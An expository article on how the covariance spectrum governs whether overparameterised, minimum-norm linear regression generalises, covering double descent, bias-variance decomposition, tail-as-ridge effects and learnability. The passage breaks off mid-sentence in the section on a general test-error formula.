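# How the covariance spectrum determines whether overparameterisation helps linear regression: leading and tail eigendirections

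## What are overparameterised linear regression and the covariance spectrum?

Linear regression predicts a number, such as a house price, as a weighted sum of measured inputs. The weights are the model's parameters, and fitting the model means estimating all p of them from n training samples, each consisting of a set of inputs and an observed label. If p is larger than n, the model is *overparameterised* and can generally match every training label exactly, including any random error in the labels. Statisticians call this exact fit *interpolation*.

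Some models that interpolate noisy data predict new data well and others fail badly, though textbooks used to present such interpolation as the standard picture of a bad fit. For linear regression, the difference depends mostly on the *covariance spectrum* (a list of how much the inputs vary along each of p perpendicular directions) and where the true signal lies among those directions.

Interest in the question came from neural networks. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) showed that an image classifier with 1.6 million parameters could fit 50,000 training images perfectly even when the labels were random. The same network, trained on the true labels without data augmentation or weight decay, still classified 86% of new images correctly. Researchers soon found similar behaviour in linear models, whose error they could write down exactly, as Dar, Muthukumar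 and Baraniuk recount in *A Farewell to the Bias-Variance Tradeoff?* (2021).

### The model and its spectrum

The labels follow

$$y = x\cdot\theta^* + \varepsilon ,$$

where the input $x$ is a vector of p numbers with mean zero and covariance matrix $\Sigma = \mathbb{E}[xx^T]$, the true coefficients are $\theta^*$, and the noise $\varepsilon$ has mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$ and is independent of $x$. The n training inputs form the rows of an n × p matrix $X$. From here on $y$ also stands for the vector of the n training labels.

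The spectrum is easiest to see with p = 2, where the inputs are points in a plane. Suppose each coordinate has variance 5 and the two have covariance 4. The points then form an ellipse stretched along the diagonal. Their variance along any unit vector $v$ is $v^T\Sigma v$, which is 5 along the horizontal axis. The variance is largest along the diagonal $(1,1)/\sqrt2$, where it is 9, and smallest along the perpendicular direction $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$, where it is 1. These two directions are the axes of the ellipse and the eigenvectors of $\Sigma$, and 9 and 1 are the eigenvalues.

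With more inputs, we find the directions one at a time, as Johnstone describes in *High Dimensional Statistical Inference and Random Matrices*. The eigenvector $v_1$ is the direction of greatest variance, $v_2$ is the direction of greatest variance perpendicular to $v_1$, and so on. The variances along them are the eigenvalues $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots \ge \lambda_p$, which add up to the total variance of the inputs.

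Johnstone's example is a data set of the frequencies of 38 genes at 400 places in Europe. The first three directions carry 27%, 18% and 11% of the variance, which leaves 44% for the other 35, or a little over 1% each on average. Many data sets have roughly this shape, with a few *leading* directions of large variance (the head) and a long *tail* of directions that each have little variance but together have a lot. The boundary between head and tail depends partly on the fit, because it depends on how the eigenvalues compare with the effective ridge κ, the total shrinkage acting on the coefficients.

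### Least squares, ridge and the minimum-norm solution

Least squares picks the coefficients that minimise $\|y - X\theta\|^2$, the sum of squared residuals on the training data. When p ≤ n and the inputs are in general position, the unique solution is $(X^TX)^{-1}X^Ty$. When p > n, $X^TX$ has no inverse and a (p − n)-dimensional family of coefficient vectors fits the labels exactly, so training error cannot be used to choose among them.

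Ridge regression removes the ambiguity by charging for length. It minimises $\|y - X\theta\|^2 + \delta\|\theta\|^2$ for some penalty δ > 0, and the solution has two equivalent forms:

$$\hat\theta_\delta = (X^TX + \delta I)^{-1}X^Ty = X^T(XX^T + \delta I)^{-1}y .$$

(Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, divide the squared residuals by n before adding the penalty, so their λ is δ/n.) The second form still makes sense at δ = 0 when p > n and $X$ has rank n. Letting the penalty shrink to zero gives

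$$\hat\theta = X^T(XX^T)^{-1}y ,$$

the *minimum-norm solution*. It fits every label, since multiplying by $X$ returns $y$. It is also the shortest vector that does so. Any other interpolating vector is $\hat\theta + u$ with $Xu = 0$, which makes $u$ perpendicular to every training input and hence to $\hat\theta$, so by Pythagoras adding $u$ can only make the vector longer. The penalty has gone, though the shrinkage has not entirely gone with it: the survey *Deep learning* (2021) describes a "self-induced regularization" in this fit that resembles a ridge term.

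Why study this interpolator out of the infinitely many? Mainly because gradient descent finds it. Start from $\theta_0 = 0$ and take steps of size η:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \eta X^T(y - X\theta_t) \quad\Rightarrow\quad \theta_t = X^T\alpha_t \ \text{ for some } \alpha_t,$$

$$X\theta_\infty = y \quad\Rightarrow\quad XX^T\alpha = y \quad\Rightarrow\quad \theta_\infty = X^T(XX^T)^{-1}y .$$

Every update is a linear combination of the training inputs, so iterates that start at zero stay in the row space of $X$, which contains only one interpolating vector. Hastie and colleagues prove convergence for any step size η up to one over the largest eigenvalue of $X^TX$. If $\theta_0$ has a component outside the row space, the answer is different, because the updates never change that component. According to *Fit without fear* (2021), stochastic gradient descent, which updates on a few samples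 at a time, reaches the same solution from zero in the overparameterised case, even with a fixed step size. With p < n and a fixed step size, it does not converge.

The evidence that a small norm is what makes interpolation work is poor. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* reports a test on handwritten digits that solves $XX^T\alpha = y$ with a matrix of similarities between images in place of $XX^T$. The test error was 1.2%. Applying a wavelet transform to the images lowered the error to 0.6% but raised the norm of the solution from about 220 to 390. The norm is a fair way to choose among interpolators of the same inputs, but a bad way to compare different sets of inputs, because the spectrum changes with the inputs.

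### What an error costs

Let $\Delta = \hat\theta - \theta^*$ be the error in the coefficients. On a new input the prediction is off by $x\cdot\Delta$, apart from the new label's own noise. Averaging the square over inputs gives the excess risk:

$$\mathbb{E}[(x\cdot\Delta)^2] = \Delta^T\Sigma\Delta = \sum_{i=1}^p \lambda_i\,(v_i\cdot\Delta)^2 .$$

The test error is this plus σ². An error in the coefficient along $v_i$ therefore adds $\lambda_i$ times its square to the test error. In the elliptical cloud above, an error of 0.1 adds 0.09 along the long axis and 0.01 along the short one. The error matters less along the short axis because new inputs rarely extend far in a low-variance direction, so the error is usually multiplied by a small number.

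A simple example has one training sample and two parameters. In coordinates along the axes of that ellipse, $\theta^* = (1, 0)$. The training input is (3, 1) and its noise is 1, so its label is 4. Any coefficients (a, b) with 3a + b = 4 interpolate this sample.

| Interpolating coefficients | Norm | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 4) | 4.00 | 25 |
| (1, 1) | 1.41 | 1 |
| (4/3, 0) | 1.33 | 1 |
| (1.2, 0.4), minimum norm | 1.26 | 0.52 |

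The minimum-norm solution spreads the label over both coordinates in proportion to the input, and does well here. The solution (7/6, 1/2) does slightly better, with an excess risk of 0.50, but choosing it requires knowing $\theta^*$.

An error in a single tail direction adds little to the excess risk, but errors in many tail directions can add up. An error of 1 in each of a thousand directions with variance 0.001 adds as much as an error of 1 in a single direction with variance 1. Small changes to the tail can therefore matter a great deal when it has many directions. *A Transport Geometry of Benign Overfitting* (2026) gives an example where changing Σ by less than 1/n in any direction moves the minimum-norm fit from benign overfitting, where the excess risk vanishes as n grows, to tempered overfitting, where it levels off above zero.

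### Bias and variance

Two different things go wrong in the fit, and substituting $y = X\theta^* + \varepsilon$ into the minimum-norm formula separates them:

$$\hat\theta - \theta^* = -\Pi\theta^* + X^T(XX^T)^{-1}\varepsilon, \qquad \Pi = I - X^T(XX^T)^{-1}X .$$

Here ε is the vector of training noise and Π projects onto the directions perpendicular to every training input. The first term is signal that the n samples never touched. The second is noise that the fit has absorbed into the coefficients. Put this into $\Delta^T\Sigma\Delta$ and average over the noise. The cross term has mean zero and drops out, which leaves

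$$\underbrace{\theta^{*T}\,\Pi\Sigma\Pi\,\theta^*}_{\text{bias}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sigma^2\,\mathrm{tr}\big[(XX^T)^{-1}X\Sigma X^T(XX^T)^{-1}\big]}_{\text{variance}} .$$

In the one-sample example, the bias is 0.18 and the variance is 0.82σ², so the expected excess risk is 1 when σ² = 1. The 0.52 in the table is lower because the noise in that draw happened to make up for part of the missing signal.

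Σ enters both terms. In *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019) point out that, within the variance term, Σ determines both how label noise spreads over the coefficients and how much the resulting coefficient errors add to the prediction error. Noise fitted along a low-variance direction can therefore have little effect on predictions for new data.

This split follows Hastie and colleagues in holding the training inputs fixed and averaging only over the noise. Dar and colleagues also average over the inputs, so their variance includes how much the missed part of the signal changes from one training set to the next. The total is the same, but bias and variance curves from different papers may not be comparable.

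### Population and sample eigenvalues

All the eigenvalues so far belong to Σ, the population covariance of the inputs. The fit uses only the sample covariance $\hat\Sigma = X^TX/n$, whose eigenvalues can be very different. Johnstone gives a typical draw with n = p = 10 and every population eigenvalue equal to 1. The sample eigenvalues range from 0.003 to 3.07, three orders of magnitude, and anyone looking only at them would wrongly conclude that the population spectrum has a head and a tail.

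For large n and p, the spread of the sample eigenvalues follows the Marčenko–Pastur law (Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer, 2026, *Mathematics of Data Science*). *Spectrum estimation for large dimensional covariance matrices using random matrix theory* gives their range when Σ = I as $(1-\sqrt{p/n})^2$ to $(1+\sqrt{p/n})^2$. With a hundred samples per parameter, the range is 0.81 to 1.21, close to the true value of 1, and with p = n it is 0 to 4. With p = 4n, three quarters of the sample eigenvalues are exactly zero, because n samples span only n directions, and the rest lie between 1 and 9.

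The variance involves both the sample and population spectra. It equals $(\sigma^2/n)\,\mathrm{tr}(\hat\Sigma^+\Sigma)$, where $\hat\Sigma^+$ inverts the nonzero eigenvalues of $\hat\Sigma$ and leaves the zeros unchanged. So the fit divides by the sample eigenvalues, and the population covariance $\Sigma$ weights the result. In Johnstone's draw, the variance is about 39σ², most of it from the single eigenvalue 0.003. Dividing by such small eigenvalues causes the error peak at p = n.

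### Three ways to add parameters

"Does adding parameters help?" has no single answer, partly because people mean different things by it.

Increasing p can mean comparing separate problems of the same type but different sizes. Each model includes every input that carries signal, and the total signal $\|\theta^*\|^2$ stays fixed. Hastie and colleagues show that when all input directions have equal variance, the bias grows past p = n because n samples cover a shrinking share of the p directions, while the variance falls. In this setting, the lowest risk over all p is on the underparameterised side.

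Another meaning is to take one fixed problem with d inputs and reveal more of them to the model. The inputs left out do not vanish from the labels. When the features are independent and lie along the eigenvectors, Dar and colleagues show that the omitted ones act exactly like extra label noise, so the model with the first p features faces a noise variance of

$$\sigma^2 + \sum_{j>p}\lambda_j\,(v_j\cdot\theta^*)^2 .$$

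Each added feature now lowers the noise as well as adding a parameter, which gives large models an advantage they lacked in the previous comparison. The size of this advantage depends on the order in which the features are added. Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, derive the exact test error for Gaussian inputs of equal variance, and plot it for n = 40, d = 100, $\|\theta^*\|^2 = 1$ and σ² = 0.04. Their formula gives the full model, with all 100 features, a test error of 0.67 in any order. If the features are added in random order, this is lower than the error of any model with p ≤ 40, none of which improves on the 1.04 of a model with no features. If they are added in order of usefulness, with squared coefficients falling as 1/j², the formula has its minimum of about 0.12 near p = 14, so the full model does worse than a much smaller one.

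The choice of features has a similar effect. Dar and colleagues ran simulations with n = 32 and d = 128, with most of the signal in the first 20 features of a cosine basis aligned with the eigenvectors. Test error fell steadily once p passed 32. With the same inputs in a Hadamard basis, which spreads the signal over all 128 features, the gain from overparameterisation was larger, but only relative to small models that all miss much of the signal. When they put most of the signal in cosine features 21 to 38, mostly outside the high-variance directions, an underparameterised model had the lowest error.

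Under the last meaning, we keep the d inputs fixed and regress on p random linear combinations of them, where p can exceed d. Once it does, further combinations add no information about the inputs and change only which interpolating predictor has the shortest coefficient vector. Fitting arbitrary labels exactly requires both p and d to be at least n. *Bias-variance decomposition of overparameterized regression with random linear features* (2022) finds three phase transitions in this model. Two are transitions to interpolation, and the third separates large bias from minimal bias. The model's phase diagram differs from that of ordinary regression.

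Plotting error against p can hide these differences. *A U-turn on Double Descent* (2023) replaces p with an effective number of parameters, measured on unseen inputs. One example is regression on principal components of random nonlinear features. Using more components raises the effective number, but adding features without using more components lowers it. Plotting error against the effective number removes the second descent and restores the traditional U-shaped curve.

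## What does adding parameters do when all input directions have equal variance?

Suppose every input direction has variance 1, so that Σ = I. The spectrum then has no leading directions and no tail, which makes this *isotropic* case a baseline for judging what an uneven spectrum changes. The direction of θ* stops mattering too. The error depends only on the noise variance σ², the signal energy r² = ‖θ*‖² and the ratio γ = p/n of parameters to samples. Hastie and colleagues prove that as n and p grow with γ held fixed, the excess risk of the minimum-norm fit tends to

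$$\begin{cases}\sigma^2\,\dfrac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} & \gamma<1,\\[2ex] r^2\left(1-\dfrac1\gamma\right)+\dfrac{\sigma^2}{\gamma-1} & \gamma>1.\end{cases}$$

Below the interpolation threshold, the fit is ordinary least squares, which is unbiased, so all the error is variance. Above it, the first term is bias and the second is variance.

The formula for γ < 1 holds for any invertible Σ. If we write the inputs as $X = Z\Sigma^{1/2}$, where the entries of $Z$ are independent with variance 1, then Σ cancels out of the variance. The spectrum matters only when p exceeds n.

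### Where the bias and variance come from

With Σ = I, the bias is $\theta^{*T}\Pi\theta^*$, the squared length of the part of θ* perpendicular to every training input. Hastie and colleagues find its average by a rotation argument. If the entries of $X$ are independent standard normals, rotating the inputs leaves their distribution unchanged, so the expected bias is the same for every θ* of length r. We can therefore replace θ* by r times each coordinate vector $e_i$ in turn and average the results:

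$$\mathbb{E}[\theta^{*T}\Pi\theta^*]=\frac{r^2}{p}\sum_{i=1}^p \mathbb{E}[e_i^T\Pi e_i]=\frac{r^2}{p}\,\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{tr}\,\Pi]=r^2\,\frac{p-n}{p}=r^2\left(1-\frac1\gamma\right).$$

In other words, n samples span n of the p dimensions, and on average they catch a fraction n/p of the signal energy.

The variance is $\sigma^2\,\mathrm{tr}[(XX^T)^{-1}]$. Each diagonal entry of $(XX^T)^{-1}$ is the reciprocal of the squared distance from one training input to the span of the others. For Gaussian inputs, this squared distance is a sum of $p - n + 1$ squared standard normals, which Belkin and colleagues use to derive an exact variance of $\sigma^2 n/(p - n - 1)$ for $p \ge n + 2$. Adding parameters moves each training input farther from the span of the others, so the fit can match the noise in a label with smaller coefficients. At $p = n$ and $p = n + 1$, the reciprocal has an infinite mean,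 so the expected risk is infinite. It is also infinite at $p = n - 1$.

### Why the error peaks at p = n

The sample eigenvalues give another view of the same divergence. Let $s_r$ be the nonzero singular values of $X$, so that $s_r^2/n$ are the nonzero sample eigenvalues. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Double Descent Demystified*, write the error that noise causes at a new input $x$ as

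$$\sum_r \frac{1}{s_r}\,(x\cdot\hat v_r)\,(\hat u_r\cdot\varepsilon),$$

where $\hat v_r$ is a direction in input space and $\hat u_r$ is the matching pattern across the n training samples. A term in this sum becomes very large when the training inputs barely vary along $\hat v_r$, the noise has a sizeable component along $\hat u_r$, and the new input extends well along $\hat v_r$.

Near p = n the first condition is almost unavoidable, because the lower edge of the Marčenko–Pastur range, $(1-\sqrt\gamma)^2$, reaches zero at γ = 1. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (Nakkiran, 2019) gives an example that, rescaled, shows how this happens. Suppose p − 1 training inputs lie along different coordinate axes and each has length √p, which is typical for p coordinates of variance 1. Every singular value is then √p. If one more input is drawn at random, nearly all of its length lies in directions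 the others cover, and its component g along the remaining axis is only of order 1. The smallest singular value falls to at most about |g|/√2. For p = 1000, that is a drop from about 32 to a value usually below 1. With fewer samples, the remaining axis would have had zero sample variance and the minimum-norm fit would have ignored it, while many more samples would have raised its variance well above zero.

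Schaeffer and colleagues ran ordinary linear regression on three real data sets (life expectancy, California house prices and diabetes), varying n instead of p. Test error spiked at the interpolation threshold in all three. The blog edition, ICLR Blogposts' *Double Descent Demystified*, reports what happened when the researchers took away one ingredient at a time:

- Setting singular values below a cutoff to zero shrank the spike or eliminated it.
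- Projecting the test inputs onto the leading singular directions of the training inputs had the same effect.
- Replacing every label with the prediction of a linear model fitted to the whole data set, which leaves no residual error to fit, made the spike disappear.

The residual error that causes the peak need not be random. It can come from a missing input or a nonlinear relationship as well as from label noise. Setting σ² = 0 in the isotropic formula removes the peak and leaves only a bias that rises from zero.

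The peak also does not depend on Gaussian inputs. *On the Universality of the Double Descent Peak in Ridgeless Regression* (2020) derives a lower bound on the excess risk that does not depend on the input distribution. Having exactly one peak is more specific to the isotropic case. *The Zero Pattern of a Design Matrix Drives Multiple Descent* (2026) attributes the single peak to a single point where the smallest singular values approach zero, and cites earlier work in which covariances with several well-separated eigenvalue scales produce several peaks.

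### Falling error can still be high error

When r² = 5 and σ² = 1, predicting zero for every input has an excess risk of 5. The formula gives the following values for the minimum-norm fit.

| γ = p/n | Bias | Variance | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 9.00 | 9.00 |
| 1.1 | 0.45 | 10.00 | 10.45 |
| 1.25 | 1.00 | 4.00 | 5.00 |
| 1.81 | 2.24 | 1.24 | 3.47 |
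| 3 | 3.33 | 0.50 | 3.83 |
| 10 | 4.50 | 0.11 | 4.61 |

The error falls a second time, but not far. Its local minimum is at $\gamma = r/(r-\sigma)$, about 1.81, where the excess risk is $2r\sigma-\sigma^2$, about 3.47. Any model with fewer than about 0.78 parameters per sample does better. Past the minimum, the fit captures less and less of the signal and the risk rises back towards 5. If $r^2 \le \sigma^2$, there is no local minimum, and the overparameterised fit is worse than predicting zero at every $\gamma$.

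Most of the improvement past p = n is recovery from the peak, which a ridge penalty would have prevented, so a second descent alone does not show that adding parameters helps. Hastie and colleagues show that optimally tuned ridge regression has lower risk than the minimum-norm fit at every γ and every signal-to-noise ratio in this model. With the best penalty for each p, the excess risk in the example rises from 0 towards 5 as p grows, passing through about 1.79 at p = n.

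Each row of the table is a separate problem. With n = 200, the first has 20 unknown coefficients and the one for γ = 1.81 has 362. Someone fitting a model to a given data set can't choose between these problems, so the table shouldn't be read as advice to use fewer parameters. Bach (2023), in *High-dimensional analysis of double descent for linear regression with random projections*, raises this objection to most of the linear analysis by Hastie and colleagues, and instead varies the number of random projections in one fixed problem.

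### When part of the signal lies in unobserved features

The verdict can change if new features bring signal that the model previously lacked. Hastie and colleagues call a regression that omits some of these features *misspecified*. Let φ be the share of the signal energy in the included features. The omitted signal $m = r^2(1-\varphi)$ again acts like label noise, in the training data and on new inputs alike. With independent features of equal variance, the limiting excess risk is

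$$\begin{cases} m+(m+\sigma^2)\,\dfrac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} & \gamma<1,\\[2ex] m+r^2\varphi\left(1-\dfrac1\gamma\right)+\dfrac{m+\sigma^2}{\gamma-1} & \gamma>1.\end{cases}$$

Everything now turns on how quickly m falls as features come in. Hastie and colleagues try $1-\varphi=(1+\gamma)^{-a}$, where a larger a means that the early features carry more of the signal. For r² = 5 and σ² = 1, the lowest excess risks on the two sides of the threshold are:

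| Decay rate a | Lowest risk with p < n | Lowest risk with p > n |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 (no features) | 4.62 at γ ≈ 5.5 |
| 1.5 | 4.93 at γ ≈ 0.1 | 4.33 at γ ≈ 3.5 |
| 5 | 2.22 at γ ≈ 0.4 | 3.52 at γ ≈ 1.8 |

When added parameters capture the signal slowly, the best model is overparameterised, but even at a = 1.5 its excess risk is only 13% below that of predicting zero. A small model can capture most of the signal before the variance rises sharply if the signal arrives quickly. In all three cases the risk eventually rises again as γ grows.

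Fixing the whole problem leads to much the same place. When Belkin and colleagues add a fixed set of d equal-variance features in random order, each one raises the expected error all the way up to the threshold (if d > n + 1). The curve has only one descent, the one after the peak. The full model beats all the models with p ≤ n when

$$\frac{r^2}{\sigma^2}>\frac{d}{d-n-1}.$$

This is also exactly the condition for the full model to beat predicting zero, so overparameterisation wins here against weak competition.

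### More data can also raise the error

The threshold depends on the ratio p/n, so one can also cross it by adding samples while keeping the model fixed. The objection that adding parameters changes the problem does not apply to this version of double descent, because the inputs and the true coefficients stay the same.

In Nakkiran's example with p = 1000, r = 1 and σ = 0.1, simulations averaged over 50 trials agree closely with the theory. The excess risk is about 0.51 at n = 500 and falls to 0.19 at n = 900. It then rises, passing 0.5 again near n = 980 and diverging at n = 1000. It does not return to its n = 900 level until about n = 1050.

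Each new sample does two things. It reveals a little more of the signal, which lowers the bias by r²/p on average. It also brings a noisy label that the model must fit exactly. Writing V for the current variance, Nakkiran's calculation puts the resulting increase at roughly

$$\frac{\sigma^2+V}{p-n}.$$

The denominator is the typical squared length of the part of the new input that lies outside the span of the old ones. As n approaches p, that part shrinks and fitting the new label adds more error. This added error equals the gain when $n=p(1-\sigma/r)$, which is 900 in the example. Between that value and n = p, discarding samples would improve the minimum-norm fit.

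A better remedy is to stop interpolating and use a ridge penalty. *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* (2020) proves that, for isotropic inputs, tuning the penalty to each sample size prevents extra samples from raising the expected test error, and the same holds for extra parameters. The paper also gives a counterexample to this guarantee with non-Gaussian data.

### The term "double descent" and its horizontal axis

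The name "double descent" comes from *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, 2018), which proposed a single curve joining the textbook U-shape to a second fall in error past interpolation. The paper demonstrated this curve with random features on handwritten digits, with small neural networks and with ensembles of decision trees. Researchers had observed the peak much earlier. According to *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (Loog, Viering and colleagues, 2020), Vallet and colleagues observed it in 1989 while varying the number of samples, Opper and colleagues gave a first theoretical account in 1990, and Duin plotted similar curves against the number of features on real data in 2000. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) cites this history as evidence that double descent is not specific to deep learning.

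Belkin, Hsu and colleagues suggest that statisticians paid little attention to double descent because they usually worked with a small fixed set of features or regularised. *Classical Statistical (In-Sample) Intuitions Don't Generalize Well* (2024) adds that much of the older theory measured error at the training inputs, with fresh noise in the labels. Measured this way, the excess error of a correctly specified model has no peak or second descent. It is σ²p/n up to p = n and exactly σ² from then on, because an interpolating fit reproduces the old noise in full.

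*A U-turn on Double Descent* proposes an effective parameter count and proves that, for p > n, the minimum-norm fit makes the same predictions as least squares on n directions extracted from the training inputs. Up to p = n, each new feature adds a coefficient to fit. After that, the number of fitted coefficients stays at n and new features only change the directions. By switching between these two ways of adding features at other points, the paper moves the peak in test error away from p = n or creates several peaks.

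The peak is also uncommon in practice. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that studies of how language models improve with size generally do not show double descent, possibly because of regularisation and early stopping.

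## How does the minimum-norm fit treat leading and tail directions?

When all directions have equal variance, adding parameters past the threshold reduces the error from noise but also loses signal. But when the spectrum has a few large eigenvalues and many small ones, the fit can recover most of the signal in the leading directions while spreading the noise so thinly over the tail that predictions barely change. This works because a wide tail has the same effect on the leading directions as a ridge penalty, even when the explicit penalty δ is zero.

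Not every tail does this. As a running example, take n = 100 samples and ten leading directions of variance 1, and add one of two tails with the same total variance of 10:

- Tail A has 10,000 directions of variance 0.001.
- Tail B has 100 directions of variance 0.1.

Tail A costs almost nothing, while tail B multiplies the noise by about 11.

### How a tail acts as a ridge penalty

The minimum-norm solution $X^T(XX^T)^{-1}y$ inverts the n × n matrix $XX^T$, whose entries are dot products between training inputs. Let $z_i = Xv_i/\sqrt{\lambda_i}$ be the vector of the n inputs' coordinates along $v_i$, rescaled to have variance 1. The matrix then splits into a head part and a tail part:

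$$XX^T=\underbrace{\sum_{i\le k}\lambda_i z_iz_i^T}_{\text{head}}+\underbrace{\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i z_iz_i^T}_{\text{tail}}.$$

The diagonal entries of the tail part are the squared lengths of the training inputs, counting only their tail coordinates, and they average $S=\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i$, the total tail variance. The off-diagonal entries are dot products between the tail coordinates of two different inputs, and they average zero. With Gaussian inputs and tail A, the diagonal entries have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 0.14, while the off-diagonal entries have a standard deviation of 0.1. The tail components of the training inputs therefore have nearly equal lengths and are nearly perpendicular, which makes the tail part close to $S$ times the identity.

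Putting $SI$ in place of the tail part gives the leading coefficients

$$\hat\theta_{\text{head}}\approx X_{\text{head}}^T\big(X_{\text{head}}X_{\text{head}}^T+SI\big)^{-1}y .$$

This is the formula for ridge regression on the leading directions alone, with penalty δ = S. The fit therefore shrinks the leading coefficients, so its leading part leaves a residual $e=y-X_{\text{head}}\hat\theta_{\text{head}}$ on the training labels.

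The full model still interpolates, so the tail has to fit the residual. The same substitution gives $\hat\theta_{\text{tail}}\approx X_{\text{tail}}^Te/S$. At training input j, the tail coordinates line up with themselves and contribute $e_j$, exactly what was missing. A new input is nearly perpendicular to all the training inputs in the tail, so it picks up only a small random mixture of their residuals. The mean square of that mixture is

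$$\|e\|^2\,\frac{\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i^2}{S^2}.$$

With pure noise and tail A, $\|e\|^2$ is about 90σ² and the fraction is 1/10,000, so the tail fits nearly all of the noise exactly and adds about 0.009σ² to the test error.

### When the tail part is close to a multiple of the identity

The eigenvalues of the tail part are a better test of the substitution than the size of individual entries, because n² small entries can add up. A single direction contributes $\lambda_iz_iz_i^T$, a matrix with one nonzero eigenvalue of about $n\lambda_i$. If that eigenvalue is comparable to S, one direction can make the approximation inaccurate. Both tails have S = 10, but each direction contributes an eigenvalue of about 0.1 in tail A and about 10 in tail B.

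Bartlett and colleagues turn this comparison into a concentration lemma. For inputs with independent coordinates and light (sub-Gaussian) tails, there is a constant c ≥ 1 such that, with probability at least $1-2e^{-n/c}$, every eigenvalue μ of the tail part satisfies

$$\frac{S}{c}-c\,n\lambda_{k+1}\;\le\;\mu\;\le\;c\,\big(S+n\lambda_{k+1}\big).$$

The constant depends on the distribution of the rescaled coordinates but not on n or the spectrum. If the effective rank $r_k=S/\lambda_{k+1}$ is at least a large enough multiple of n, the lemma implies that all n eigenvalues are within a constant factor of each other. Otherwise, the lower bound can be zero or negative, so the lemma no longer rules out eigenvalues near zero.

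This happens with tail B, for which $r_k$ = n = 100 and S = nλ_{k+1} = 10, so the lower bound is at most zero for any c ≥ 1. The tail part of the matrix does have eigenvalues near zero, since the Marčenko–Pastur law puts its eigenvalues between about 0 and 40. For tail A, with $r_k$ = 10,000, the range is 8.1 to 12.1.

Matching the tail part to $SI$ up to a constant factor is enough to bound the error, but calculating the error accurately requires a closer match. Misiakiewicz and Saeed (2024), in *A non-asymptotic theory of Kernel Ridge Regression*, require the tail part to match $SI$ within a relative error of order $\sqrt{n/r_k}$, up to logarithmic factors. The value of $\sqrt{n/r_k}$ is 0.1 for tail A and 1 for tail B.

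An explicit penalty adds δI to the same matrix, so it can make up for a poor tail. Tsigler and Bartlett (2020), in *Benign Overfitting in Ridge Regression*, work out when it is necessary. If nλ_{k+1} is much larger than S for every k, only a substantial explicit penalty can keep the eigenvalues within a constant factor of each other. If S exceeds nλ_{k+1} by a large enough factor, the tail keeps them that close by itself, and a small positive δ has little effect. With a very wide tail, even a *negative* δ can be useful, because it cancels part of the penalty that the tail supplies and so reduces the bias without increasing the variance much.

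### The effective ridge and learnability

The substitution of $SI$ requires a choice of k, and it ignores the variation within the tail. A more exact version treats every direction in the same way. Let $G=XX^T+\delta I$. If the true signal lies along $v_i$, the fit recovers a fraction $\lambda_iz_i^TG^{-1}z_i$ of its coefficient. To find this fraction, remove direction i from the matrix, leaving $G_{-i}=G-\lambda_iz_iz_i^T$, a step that Bartlett and colleagues also use. The standard formula for the inverse after a rank-one change gives

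$$\lambda_iz_i^TG^{-1}z_i=\frac{\lambda_iq_i}{1+\lambda_iq_i},\qquad q_i=z_i^TG_{-i}^{-1}z_i .$$

Since $z_i$ is independent of $G_{-i}$ and its entries have variance 1, $q_i$ is close to the trace of $G_{-i}^{-1}$. Removing one direction usually changes that trace very little, so every $q_i$ is close to the same number, $\mathrm{tr}\,G^{-1}$. Call its reciprocal κ. The recovered fraction is then approximately

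$$L_i=\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\kappa},$$

the *learnability* of direction i. Adding up the fractions over all directions gives $\mathrm{tr}(G^{-1}XX^T)=n-\delta\,\mathrm{tr}\,G^{-1}=n-\delta/\kappa$. This leaves one equation for κ:

$$n=\sum_i\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\kappa}+\frac{\delta}{\kappa}.$$

The right-hand side falls as κ rises, so for p > n the equation has exactly one positive solution, even at δ = 0. This κ is the effective ridge. It depends only on n, δ and the spectrum, not on the labels.

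At δ = 0 the learnabilities sum to n, because $X^T(XX^T)^{-1}X$ projects onto the n-dimensional space that the training inputs span, and the diagonal entries of such a projection sum to n in any basis. *More Is Better in Modern Machine Learning* (Simon, Karkada and colleagues, 2023) calls this a "conservation law". The spectrum determines how the fit divides this total among the directions. With tail A, the learnabilities of the ten leading directions sum to 9.0, and those of the 10,000 tail directions sum to the other 91.0. With a positive penalty, the total falls to n − δ/κ.

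The equation also shows precisely how a tail resembles a penalty. If every tail eigenvalue is much smaller than κ, then $\lambda_i/(\lambda_i+\kappa)\approx\lambda_i/\kappa$, and

$$n\approx\sum_{i\le k}L_i+\frac{S+\delta}{\kappa}\quad\Rightarrow\quad\kappa\approx\frac{S+\delta}{n-\sum_{i\le k}L_i}.$$

κ depends on the total tail variance and the explicit penalty only through their sum. For tail A, the approximation gives κ ≈ 10/(100 − 9.0) ≈ 0.110, and the exact value is 0.109. Dividing S by all 100 samples would give 0.100, which is a little low because the leading directions use up about nine samples.

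The effective ridge κ also marks the boundary between leading and tail directions. A direction with λ_i = κ has learnability ½, and Cheng and Montanari (2022), in *Dimension free ridge regression*, therefore count all directions with λ_i ≥ κ as leading. Because κ falls as the sample size grows, a tail direction can become a leading one with more data.

Hastie and colleagues express the same result through a constant $c_0$, which solves

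$$1-\frac1\gamma=\frac1p\sum_i\frac{1}{1+c_0\gamma\lambda_i}.$$

Setting $\kappa=1/(c_0\gamma)$ turns each term into $\kappa/(\lambda_i+\kappa)=1-L_i$, and multiplying by p gives $\sum_iL_i=n$. When Σ = I, this becomes $p/(1+\kappa)=n$, so κ = γ − 1, $c_0=1/(\gamma(\gamma-1))$, and every direction has learnability n/p. The preprint gives $c_0$ as the reciprocal, γ(γ − 1), which satisfies neither its equation for $c_0$ nor its isotropic bias formula.

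### The general formula for test error

Learnability determines how much signal the fit misses, but we also need the effect of noise. Cheng and Montanari show that a much simpler problem has the same predicted error. In this *equivalent sequence model*, there is a single noisy observation for each direction,

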